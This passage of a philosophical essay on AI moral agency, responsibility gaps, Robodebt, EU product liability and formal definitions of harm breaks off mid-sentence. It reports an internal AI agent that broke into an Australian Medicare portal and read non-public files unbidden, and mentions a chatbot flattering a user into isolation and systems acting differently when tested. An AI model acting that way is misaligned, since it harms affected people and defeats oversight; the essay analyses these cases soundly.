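Jen Semler, a philosopher now at Cornell Tech, rejects Véliz's conclusion. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she considers four capacities that moral agency requires: the ability to act, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. She argues that a being could have each of them without consciousness, so it is plausible that some non-conscious beings could be moral agents.

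People mean several things when they say that moral agency requires consciousness. Semler mentions one of them, the "searchlight view", on which people are responsible only for what they are consciously aware of when they act. George Sher named this view to argue against it, and ordinary cases of forgetting suggest he was right. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school isn't aware of his mistake while he is making it, but she can still blame him. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, conclude that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it. The father's case doesn't refute Véliz, however, because she requires that an agent be able to feel, and he is able to even if he felt nothing about his daughter that afternoon.

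Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls's sense of justice includes acting *from* principles of justice and not just in line with them, which seems to require some inner experience. Rawls worried about citizens who obey fair rules only while it suits them and will stop once they are powerful enough. On this reading, the fault in such citizens is that their commitment is fragile, not that they lack feeling. A machine could have a commitment that held up across a wide range of circumstances, whether or not it felt anything.

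Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that, as Kant observed, we can never be certain of anyone's motives, including our own, so it would be unfair to demand proof of motives from machines. Machines are in one respect easier to check, because researchers could place a system in the majority in a simulated vote, then in the minority, and see whether it kept to the same principles when they put it at a disadvantage. Researchers could also alter its internal workings to find out which considerations affected its decision. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognize a test and behave differently outside it.

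Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of commitment may be too broad. They say it could be supplied by, among other mechanisms, software that monitors a system's proposed actions and blocks those that break the rules. But if an official accepts every bribe and a secretary always sends the money back, the office is reliably honest and the official still isn't. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that the filter is part of the agent, as a person's second thoughts are part of her. But second thoughts are her own assessment of what she was about to do, while a filter may only match patterns. So acting from a principle requires more than reliability, even if what's missing isn't feeling.

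Their argument also has a limited aim. Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share without first agreeing about the mind, so that conception can't include a disputed theory of desire. This gives a legislature a good reason not to write a sentience requirement into its account of citizenship, but it doesn't show that Véliz's theory of valuing is false.

Even if a being without experience could be a moral agent, it might not be a suitable replacement for a human one. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that developers have built such a being and asks whether it matters if it, rather than a human, makes a moral decision. We would have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors, but she argues that we may still have reason to prefer a human to an equally competent machine, especially where relationships or certain kinds of responsibility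 are involved, because the machine feels no emotions and nobody can wrong it. For example, the parents of a dying child may want the decision to stop treatment to come from someone who can find it hard.

### Between tool and wrongdoer

Some philosophers treat a system as neither a moral agent nor a neutral tool. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. They can't be agents because they lack the mental states that give rise to action, particularly intentions. But they aren't neutral, because their designers build purposes into them, and the systems continue to serve those purposes without the designers present. On her view, the heart patient's chatbot did no wrong, but an inquiry into his death would be incomplete if it left out how the chatbot worked.

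Peter-Paul Verbeek is more interested in how technology changes the people who use it. He says that it mediates between people and the world. One of his best-known examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which presents the fetus as a possible patient and its parents as people with a decision to make. Even refusing the scan is now a decision, one that earlier parents never had to make. Verbeek concludes that morality is partly a matter of things. Coeckelbergh thinks this stretches the word "morality" too far. A speed bump slows drivers down, as its designers intended, but nobody holds the bump responsible. He also objects that Verbeek's account covers both speed bumps and humanoid robots, although people experience them very differently.

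Brey (2014) suggests calling artefacts "moral factors" when they make a moral difference within a larger network of people and things. He allows that future robots might deliberate about morality, but expects them to lack other features that full moral agents need. The term "moral factor" is less likely to mislead than "moral agent", and it describes the loan-scoring model well. Brey's position, like Johnson's and Verbeek's, is compatible with the evaluation claim and doesn't depend on the wrongdoing claim.

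Coeckelbergh himself proposes that we stop asking what machines are like inside. He argues that people hold each other responsible based on appearances, and that even a court has to infer a defendant's state of mind from outward signs. If a robot appeared to be a free and thoughtful agent, people would be justified in ascribing "virtual" responsibility to it and responding with virtual blame, much as they scold a dog. In 2009 he thought no existing robot appeared this way, so the blame should go to users and designers.

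This describes much of ordinary practice, but appearances are evidence, and people can revise their judgements when they learn more. If a witness sees a man push a stranger and then learns that he was himself pushed from behind, she stops blaming him, even though what she saw looked just as bad. Appearances are also weaker evidence when somebody designs them. A company that gave its chatbot an apologetic manner could shift virtual blame from itself to the chatbot. Coeckelbergh allows for better and worse judgements of appearance, but asking whether an apology is sincere means asking about more than how it appears.

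### Whether resentment is ever fitting

P. F. Strawson took a different approach to responsibility in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", beginning with what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt. These are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me a reason to resent him.

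Resentment can be out of place for two kinds of reason. The person may have an excuse, such as not having seen the hand. Or he may be someone from whom we can't expect ordinary regard, for instance if he is a small child or severely deranged. Strawson says we take an objective attitude toward such people, meaning we think about how to treat, train or manage them. We may fear them or be fond of them, but we don't argue with them as equals.

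The objective attitude is appropriate toward most machines. A driver may kick his car in anger when it won't start, but he would feel silly if someone asked him what the car should have done out of respect for him. Véliz likewise argues that moral outrage at algorithms is misplaced because they bear us no ill will. The refused applicants in the town may reasonably resent a bank that keeps the model after learning what it does, but not the model itself.

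A chatbot is harder to classify because people do argue with it. Suppose training leads one to flatter users because flattery keeps them talking, and it encourages a lonely woman to break off contact with her sister. When she finds out why it flattered her, she may feel that it used her. If the company rewarded the chatbot for long conversations and ignored the effects, the company is the proper target of her resentment. But even if the company had tried hard to prevent this, the chatbot's answers would still show a pattern of giving too little weight to her interests, which we would call indifference in a person.

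Whether it counts as indifference in a chatbot depends partly on what resentment is for. If resentment is only a response to how much weight someone gives our interests, the woman's may be fitting, because a system can give things weight without feeling. But when we resent someone, we also seem to demand that he recognize what he did and regret it. A chatbot can produce an apology and may even answer differently afterwards, but if regret has to hurt, a system that feels nothing cannot meet that demand. Madva draws on Strawson in this way to argue, against Levy, that responsibility does require the capacity for felt experience. The dispute about resentment is therefore also a dispute about premise (3) of Véliz's argument.

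### How people judge AI systems

Psychologists can find out whom people blame without deciding whether the blame is justified. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. They recruited a sample that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 975 people who passed every attention check. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered questions on scales from 0 to 100.

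| What people rated | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and self-control | Jennie, a robot puppy: 22 | Cicero, a game-playing program: 39 | 94 |
| Feeling pain and pleasure | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner: 5 | Jennie: 17 | 97 |
| Capacity to do wrong | Roomba: 23 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car: 55 | 94 |
| Capacity to be wronged | Roomba: 18 | Jennie: 36 | 95 |

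Participants thought ChatGPT had about as much feeling as a rock, but rated its capacity to do wrong about as high as a cat's. They rated the self-driving car's capacity about as high as a chimpanzee's, though well below a corporation's. So they ascribed some moral agency to things they thought felt almost nothing, and don't seem to share Véliz's view in its strict form.

Low scores may mean very little, however, since participants gave a dinner plate 9 out of 100 for its capacity to do wrong. Ladak and colleagues measured this capacity by asking how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Someone could answer the first question by thinking about how terrible it would be if a car ran a person over, which is closer to the evaluation claim than to the wrongdoing claim. This might explain why the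 car scored highest, while Cicero, which participants thought the best planner, scored much lower.

AI systems that people thought could feel more still got higher scores for moral agency, and this effect was about as large as that of seeming able to plan. Designers can therefore change how much responsibility people ascribe to a product by making it seem to have feelings. Ladak and colleagues warn that this could draw responsibility away from developers.

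### A moral code for a chatbot

In 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to guide the behaviour of its chatbot, Claude. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe it as an account of the model's character, values and aims that goes far beyond a list of permitted and forbidden behaviour and is meant to give Claude a general sense of what it ought to value. The constitution leaves open whether Claude has any experience, so Anthropic has set moral standards for a system without first deciding whether it feels.

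This could be taken to show that Anthropic regards Claude as something that can do wrong, although companies also set standards for brakes, and a brake that fails them is merely defective. Unlike a brake standard, the constitution includes reasons for its standards, which makes sense if Claude can act on them. But Anthropic might include reasons simply because a model trained on them behaves better in situations that no rule covers. The explanations would then be a training method, and they would work whether or not Claude could act for a reason in Véliz's sense.

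The constitution still gives people a standard for criticizing what Claude does. If Claude lied to a user, she could point out that it had fallen short of the honesty Anthropic asks of it, and Anthropic would have a reason to correct it. She would not need to decide whether Claude had wronged her or only malfunctioned. That question would matter more if she wanted to blame Claude, or if Anthropic tried to excuse itself by blaming Claude.

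## Who answers for what a system does

Some people resist moral judgements about AI systems because they fear that if a chatbot can do wrong, or even just be bad for people, its makers may blame the chatbot. At least one company has tried this. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took Air Canada to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay him.

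The excuse is better when the makers did take care and still could not have foreseen the harm.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

People usually excuse someone who had no control over what happened, or who could not have known that it would happen. If a driver's brakes fail without warning the day after a mechanic checked them, nobody blames her for the crash. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn from experience give their makers and operators this kind of excuse. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But Matthias thought that nobody could predict, even in principle, what a learning machine would go on to do, so it would be unfair to hold its maker or operator responsible. His argument can be set out like this:

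1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. Some learning systems do harm that nobody who made or used them could have predicted or prevented.
3. The systems don't deserve blame either.
4. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning systems do.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

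In a 2007 article on "killer robots", Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons whose behaviour can change as they learn, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined such a weapon bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender. It might be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the weapon's behaviour could change, or the commanding officer, who could not predict what it would do. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer.

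The bank's loan-scoring model left a milder gap of this kind in the months before anyone learned about the cash wages.

However, premise (2) is easy to overstate. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park can't predict which child it will bite, but he can predict that it may bite one, and that is enough to blame him. Similarly, a company that can't foresee a chatbot's exact words may still know that it sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. Unpredictability excuses the company only if the kind of harm was unforeseeable, or if the company took reasonable precautions against it. Even a company that doesn't know about a risk can be at fault for not testing.

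It can also be hard to tell a real gap in responsibility from a lack of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a technology is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible when something goes wrong. If forty engineers worked on a model and one of them ignored a warning, that engineer deserves blame even if no investigator ever identifies them. This problem calls for better records rather than a new theory of responsibility.

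### Whether the gap is real

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of machine. Besides blaming someone, people who hold him responsible ask for explanations, demand changes and impose conditions, and they can do some of this even when nobody meets the usual tests for blame. For example, the townspeople could ask the bank to explain the refusals and change the model. This answers Matthias only in part, because it gives the townspeople something to do about the refusals but doesn't refute his conclusion that nobody deserved blame for them.

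Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are at least four responsibility gaps, with different causes. They criticize people who treat the problem as unsolvable, people who dismiss it, and people who expect a single technical or legal fix. The loan-scoring model illustrates why a remedy for one gap may do little for another.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
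| Culpability | Anyone people can fairly blame | Nobody at the bank foresaw the refusals in the town | A duty to test for such patterns, so that failing to look is itself a fault |
| Moral accountability | Anyone involved who can explain what happened | A clerk can't tell an applicant why the model refused her | A model whose grounds the staff can understand |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | A welfare office uses the same model and can't say how it works | Public records and an outside inspector |
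| Active responsibility | People who know what they should do to prevent harm, and can do it | The engineers assume that fairness is the lawyers' job | A named person with the time and authority to check |

An explanation from the clerk would help the applicant even if nobody was to blame, and a court could find someone at fault without making the model any easier to understand.

An institution can also settle in advance who will answer for a system. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon before anyone used it, even if nothing else connected her to what it later did. The bank could ask an executive to do the same for its model. If she has no say over the model, a critic could fairly call her a well-paid scapegoat, since agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it. But if she can refuse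 to approve it, she has a strong reason to ask how it treats people with thin records, and she will be at fault if she doesn't. So the arrangement works mainly by giving someone the control and knowledge that Matthias says are missing.

### Robodebt

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that responsibility gaps can arise with systems that don't learn. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to 2019 to collect debts from welfare recipients, used a rule simple enough to apply by hand.

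The rule compared the income that people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Spread evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year, this comes to

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

She truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if she earned $1,000 a fortnight the whole time. The program would calculate that the government had overpaid her. The Daily Aus's *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the program sent out debt notices without human oversight, for a total of more than $1.7 billion in unlawful debts. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful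 in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It had heard from 115 witnesses, including people who described their fear when debt collectors contacted them. SBS's *Robodebt Commissioner recommends civil and criminal charges* (2023) reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that ministers and departmental staff had failed in their duties, among them the former prime minister Scott Morrison. She recommended civil and criminal proceedings against some of the people involved, but named them only in a sealed chapter. The Daily Aus's podcast *Crude and cruel* (2023) reports that she accused officials of dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's illegality.

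None of Matthias's conditions for a gap applied. Anyone who understood the averaging could have predicted that it would produce false debts for people with irregular work. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission found that officials knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. They also had control, since the government could have stopped the notices at any time.

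Even so, automation probably made the harm easier to do and harder to stop. A caseworker who had to sign each notice might have seen that the student was out of work. With nobody looking at individual cases, the student had to disprove the debt herself, and no single official had to face her. This left a gap in accountability, even though people were still culpable for the harm.

The commission also judged the scheme itself, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in a passage quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It still blamed the people who used the scheme's formula. Their conduct needed an explanation because the formula had done harm.

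### The Medicare portal

Unpredictability is a more plausible excuse for an incident in June 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was using an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as visiting websites, to research medical spending. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it ran commands on the server and read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

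OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September, they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address it keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff didn't see the message until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

A parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. The Straits Times's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. He agreed that Australia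 might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said the email was low-key because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

There is no responsibility gap about the delay. People at OpenAI knew what had happened and decided when to report it and to whom.

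The break-in is harder to judge. Nobody told the agent to do it, and OpenAI calls it unintentional. Probably no one could have predicted that this agent would attack this portal. But OpenAI chose to give internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet. Such monitoring was evidently possible, but that doesn't prove OpenAI was negligent to do without it in June. Whether it was negligent depends on what it already knew about how its agents behaved, and the company holds most of the evidence.

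On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said his government had accepted every recommendation of a review of the incident. Reuters's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says these include making AI companies report breaches and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the people in charge of a system did not intend. The government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and expects to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Nobody has faced charges. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the federal police said in November they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

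One of the review's 18 recommendations was that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such a law, a court would have to judge whether what the agent did was harmful and whether the company's precautions were reasonable. It would not have to decide whether the agent or anybody at the company meant any harm.

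### Liability without a guilty mind

Civil law can go further and make a company pay even if it took good precautions. This is called strict liability, and European countries have applied it to defective products since a 1985 directive. If a kettle's handle comes off and the water scalds someone, she doesn't have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends these rules to software, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. In general, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. For AI, courts may consider how a product keeps learning after its sale.

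Suppose the family of the man who stopped taking his heart tablets brought a claim under the new rules. They would argue that people are entitled to expect a chatbot not to tell heart patients to stop taking prescribed medicine. They would also have to show that he stopped because of its answer and that stopping killed him. If the company withheld evidence the court had ordered it to disclose, the court could presume the chatbot was defective unless the company proved otherwise. The company might reply that the answer was only information. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive doesn't count media content or e-books as products, and a court might have to decide whether bad advice from a chatbot is a defect in software or more like a mistake in a book.

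The directive also deals with part of Matthias's problem. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* says this can include defects that emerge through machine learning. So a company can't escape liability merely because its system learned the dangerous behaviour later. It may still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can abolish that defence.

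EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June, and that ten others had published drafts. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that Germany's new rules would cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. Products already on the market by that date generally stay under the old rules. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment for software in October, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

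The law leaves out many of the harms discussed here. It covers only injury and death, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The loan applicants in the town would get nothing, because it doesn't cover losing work for lack of a loan. Services Australia could not have used such a law against OpenAI either, since only individual people can claim.

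Strict liability also can't replace blame, because it compensates people for harm without settling whether anyone was culpable. A company that pays the heart patient's family under the directive admits no wrongdoing, and the family may still reasonably want to know whether someone ignored a warning.

### Whether judging the system lets people off

Even if a chatbot could do wrong, that alone would not reduce its makers' responsibility. Blame is not a fixed amount to be divided, even among people. If two thieves carry a piano out of a house together, each is guilty of the whole theft. People who worry that blaming a system would excuse its makers wrongly assume that whatever blame falls on the system comes off the makers.

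But people may still reason as though blame were fixed, and the words they use can encourage this. In 2020, Alexis Fritz and colleagues argued against describing computers as moral agents without responsibility. They criticized Floridi, Johnson and Verbeek for including what computers do in accounts of moral agency, and wanted to reserve the term "moral agent" for humans. They thought that only distinguishing between people, machines and the relations between them does justice to both human responsibility and the moral significance of what computers do.

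Their worry is reasonable, since "the algorithm decided" is a convenient excuse for an official who approved the algorithm. But they object to calling the system an agent, and the evaluation claim doesn't involve calling it one. They accept that a computer's behaviour matters morally, which is close to the evaluation claim.

Blaming people for what a system does often requires judging the system first. The family can't claim compensation without showing that the chatbot was unsafe, and a prosecutor could not use the proposed Australian offence without showing that a model had done something harmful. A company that wanted to avoid responsibility would do better to persuade everyone that its system was neutral and there was nothing to explain.

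The greater danger is the opposite mistake, in which people find someone to blame and then stop thinking about the system. A government could dismiss every official behind Robodebt, and their honest replacements could still run the same sort of program. For this reason the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations as well as its referrals. Two called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor those decisions. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report*, a Senate committee later had to urge the government to carry them out.

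## Which effects count as an AI system's own

Whether a bank's model is good or bad for applicants depends on what they would have had instead, such as the loan officers it replaced or a different model. The alternative someone picks for this comparison is the baseline.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans in a year and 900 of them would repay. The officers would wrongly refuse 120 of the 900. The model wrongly refuses 90, including 60 the officers would have accepted.

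| People who would repay | Model accepts | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers would accept | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Officers would refuse | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 810 | 90 | 900 |

The model makes a net 30 fewer mistakes than the officers, because 90 people get loans that the officers would have denied them and 60 people are denied loans that the officers would have given them. The difference also depends on what the model is compared with. If the bank could have bought a better model that wrongly refuses only 70 people, its own model makes 20 more mistakes than that alternative. If the bank would otherwise have stopped lending because officers cost too much, the model makes 810 fewer mistakes, since all 900 people would have gone without loans.

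All of these comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions. Comparing the model with the officers shows whether the switch was a good idea, and comparing it with the better model helps the bank decide what to do next. The comparison with no lending matters only if the bank really might have stopped lending. A salesman will prefer the baseline that makes the model look best, and a critic may choose a model that never errs, which nobody can build. So anyone who names a baseline should also give some reason to think it could have happened.

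The error counts alone don't determine how many people lose by the switch. If the officers would also have made all 90 of the model's mistakes, nobody would lose and 30 people would gain. If the officers and the model never made the same mistake, 90 people would lose and 120 would gain. To find out how many mistakes overlap, the bank would have to ask officers to judge some of the same applications without seeing the model's scores. It would also have to lend to a few people it would normally refuse, to see whether they repay.

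### Being worse off than otherwise

The 60 people who lost loans may say that the model harmed them. Many philosophers would agree, because they accept the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. The switch to the model therefore harmed the 60, benefited the 90, and neither harmed nor benefited the 30 whom the officers would also have refused.

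The counterfactual account gives strange results when something else would have done the same damage. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the account implies that Alice didn't harm him, though almost everyone thinks she did. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and software can produce it too. For example, a program might refuse an applicant whom a hostile manager would have refused an hour later.

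An outcome is overdetermined when two causes operate together and either would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a woman needs both a mortgage and an insurance policy to buy a flat, and the bank and the insurer use the same model, which rejects her. If either company had accepted her, the other's refusal would still have stopped the purchase. By the counterfactual test, neither refusal harmed her, even though she could not buy the flat. A chatbot that shifts thousands of votes raises a similar problem, because each of those votes may make no difference on its own to who wins.

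To solve this problem, Derek Parfit suggested that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. The two refusals would then jointly harm the woman. But the two refusals and a football match in Peru would also count as jointly harming her, since she would have her flat if none of the three had happened. The account needs a rule that excludes the football match, and Neil Feit has developed the best-known version of such an account. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Plural harm*, argue that his version and a more recent one are both fatally flawed, and they doubt that any appeal to joint harm will solve these problems.

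Another repair, Daniel Immerman's "worse than nothing" account, changes the baseline by comparing what an agent did with doing nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that it fails when someone does several things at once. A man might hand his neighbour $50 while taking $20 from her pocket. If he had done nothing, she would be $30 poorer, yet the theft surely harmed her. A company makes much the same mistake if it answers every complaint about a chatbot's bad advice by saying that users are better off with the chatbot than without it.

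The counterfactual account also has trouble distinguishing harm from a failure to help. In a well-known example, Batman decides to keep some golf clubs that he would otherwise have given to Robin. Robin would have been better off with them, so the account counts Batman's decision as a harm, which seems wrong. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the answer depends on what Robin could reasonably expect. On their view, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

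Expectations of this kind matter when judging whether a bank harms applicants by not using the better loan model. If the model has just come on the market, the bank seems only to have missed a chance to help some of them. If every other bank has used it for ten years, a creditworthy applicant refused by the old model has a much better case that the bank harmed her. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme gives a more general reason to compare an act with only some of its alternatives. He argues that each situation raises particular questions about what is good for a person, and that only some of the available acts bear directly on those questions.

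Ben Bradley, who pressed the problems of pre-emption and failing to benefit, concluded that philosophers should replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones. People who only want to know whether a system is good or bad for those it affects can follow his advice and report that 60 people lose and 90 gain compared with the officers, without using the word "harm". A judge deciding whether one of the 60 deserves compensation probably can't do without the notion of harm.

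### Two definitions for machines

Engineers who want a program to avoid harm need a definition that it can apply. Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual account, but compare an action with a default action that somebody has to choose. Let U measure how well things go for a person. The expected harm of an action is

$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big]$$

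Because of the maximum, only cases in which the person would have done better under the default add to the expected harm, h, and 𝔼 averages over chance. Swapping the two U terms gives the expected benefit, b. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in average welfare from choosing the action over the default is always b − h. If a loan counts as 1 for a person who would repay and a refusal counts as 0, the bank's switch produces 90 units of benefit and 60 of harm, so the gain is 30.

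The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, who are allergic to it. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment. With the first, 60 are cured and half of the remaining 40 recover by themselves. With the second, 20 die, 10 of whom would have recovered untreated. Compared with no treatment, the expected harm is therefore 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. They say doctors systematically prefer the first, although a program that compared only survival rates would rate the two equally.

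They also fitted a model to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. In that model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

The definition also separates losses that a program causes from losses that would have happened anyway. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment in a volatile market. It can multiply her stake, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant designed to avoid variable returns will never choose the trade, because her return would still vary with the market. If its penalty for variation is high enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant designed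 to avoid harming Alice, where harm is measured against leaving her investment alone, never cancels it, and makes the trade if its penalty for harm is high enough.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome leaves the person below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

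To test for causation, they imagine a different action and allow some actual facts to be held fixed. In the case of the stolen golf clubs, they can hold fixed that Eve stole nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone, so Alice's theft harmed him.

They apply the definition to a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car on a motorway. Its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over after a warning, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's welfare is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and the default is 1. The first condition holds because 0.5 is less than 1. The second holds because, if we keep fixed the fact that Bob's car didn't hit the other one, he would have been unhurt had it not hit the fence either. Steering into the fence therefore harmed Bob.

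The manufacturer can reply that Bob would otherwise have been hurt far worse. Beckers and colleagues therefore define strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, Bob would have scored 0, so the car did not strictly harm him. But Bob says that the car could have warned him at once, and that he would have swerved around the obstacle and scored 1. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him. Under this definition, he and the manufacturer disagree about whether the car could have warned him and whether the warning would have worked, which the definition can't settle.

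Each group has criticized the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues consider a doctor who prescribes a standard medicine to a patient who turns out to have a rare, severe allergy to it. If the standard treatment is the default action, the doctor has done what the default requires and, by the formula, has caused no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that "no treatment" is the sensible default here.

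Their own counterexample is a soldier drowning in a river while two enemy marksmen watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the shore and the second marksman kills the soldier. A rescue would not have saved him, because the first marksman would have shot him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first marksman never fired, a rescue would have saved him, so by Beckers and colleagues' test the officer harmed him. That seems wrong, and it suggests that the test allows too many facts to be held fixed.

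Richens and colleagues avoid this result by letting the user choose between total harm, which includes everything an action leads to, and direct harm, which leaves out effects that pass through certain other events. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has given a principled way to choose. Suppose a charity hears about the 60 people who lost loans and lends to all of them. The total harm is now zero, but it would be odd to credit the model for the charity's generosity. Direct harm leaves out the charity's loans. But leaving out every effect that passes through other people's choices would exclude almost all of a chatbot's effects on the world, since they depend on what its users do with its answers.

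Neither definition specifies a baseline. A bank could make its model look harmless by choosing the model's decisions as the default action, or by setting default welfare at the level of a person without a loan. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults. They describe a hospital program that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what would have happened if a doctor had read his scan, while the hospital compares its program with other ways of reading everybody's scans. One of the 60 loan applicants could have the same argument with the bank, and she may be right that she lost a loan because of the model even if the bank is right to keep it.

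### When every lender uses the same model

A person whom one bank wrongly refuses can usually try another. Suppose three banks serve the region, all 900 creditworthy people are willing to apply to each, and each bank wrongly refuses one in ten of them. If the banks' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same person is

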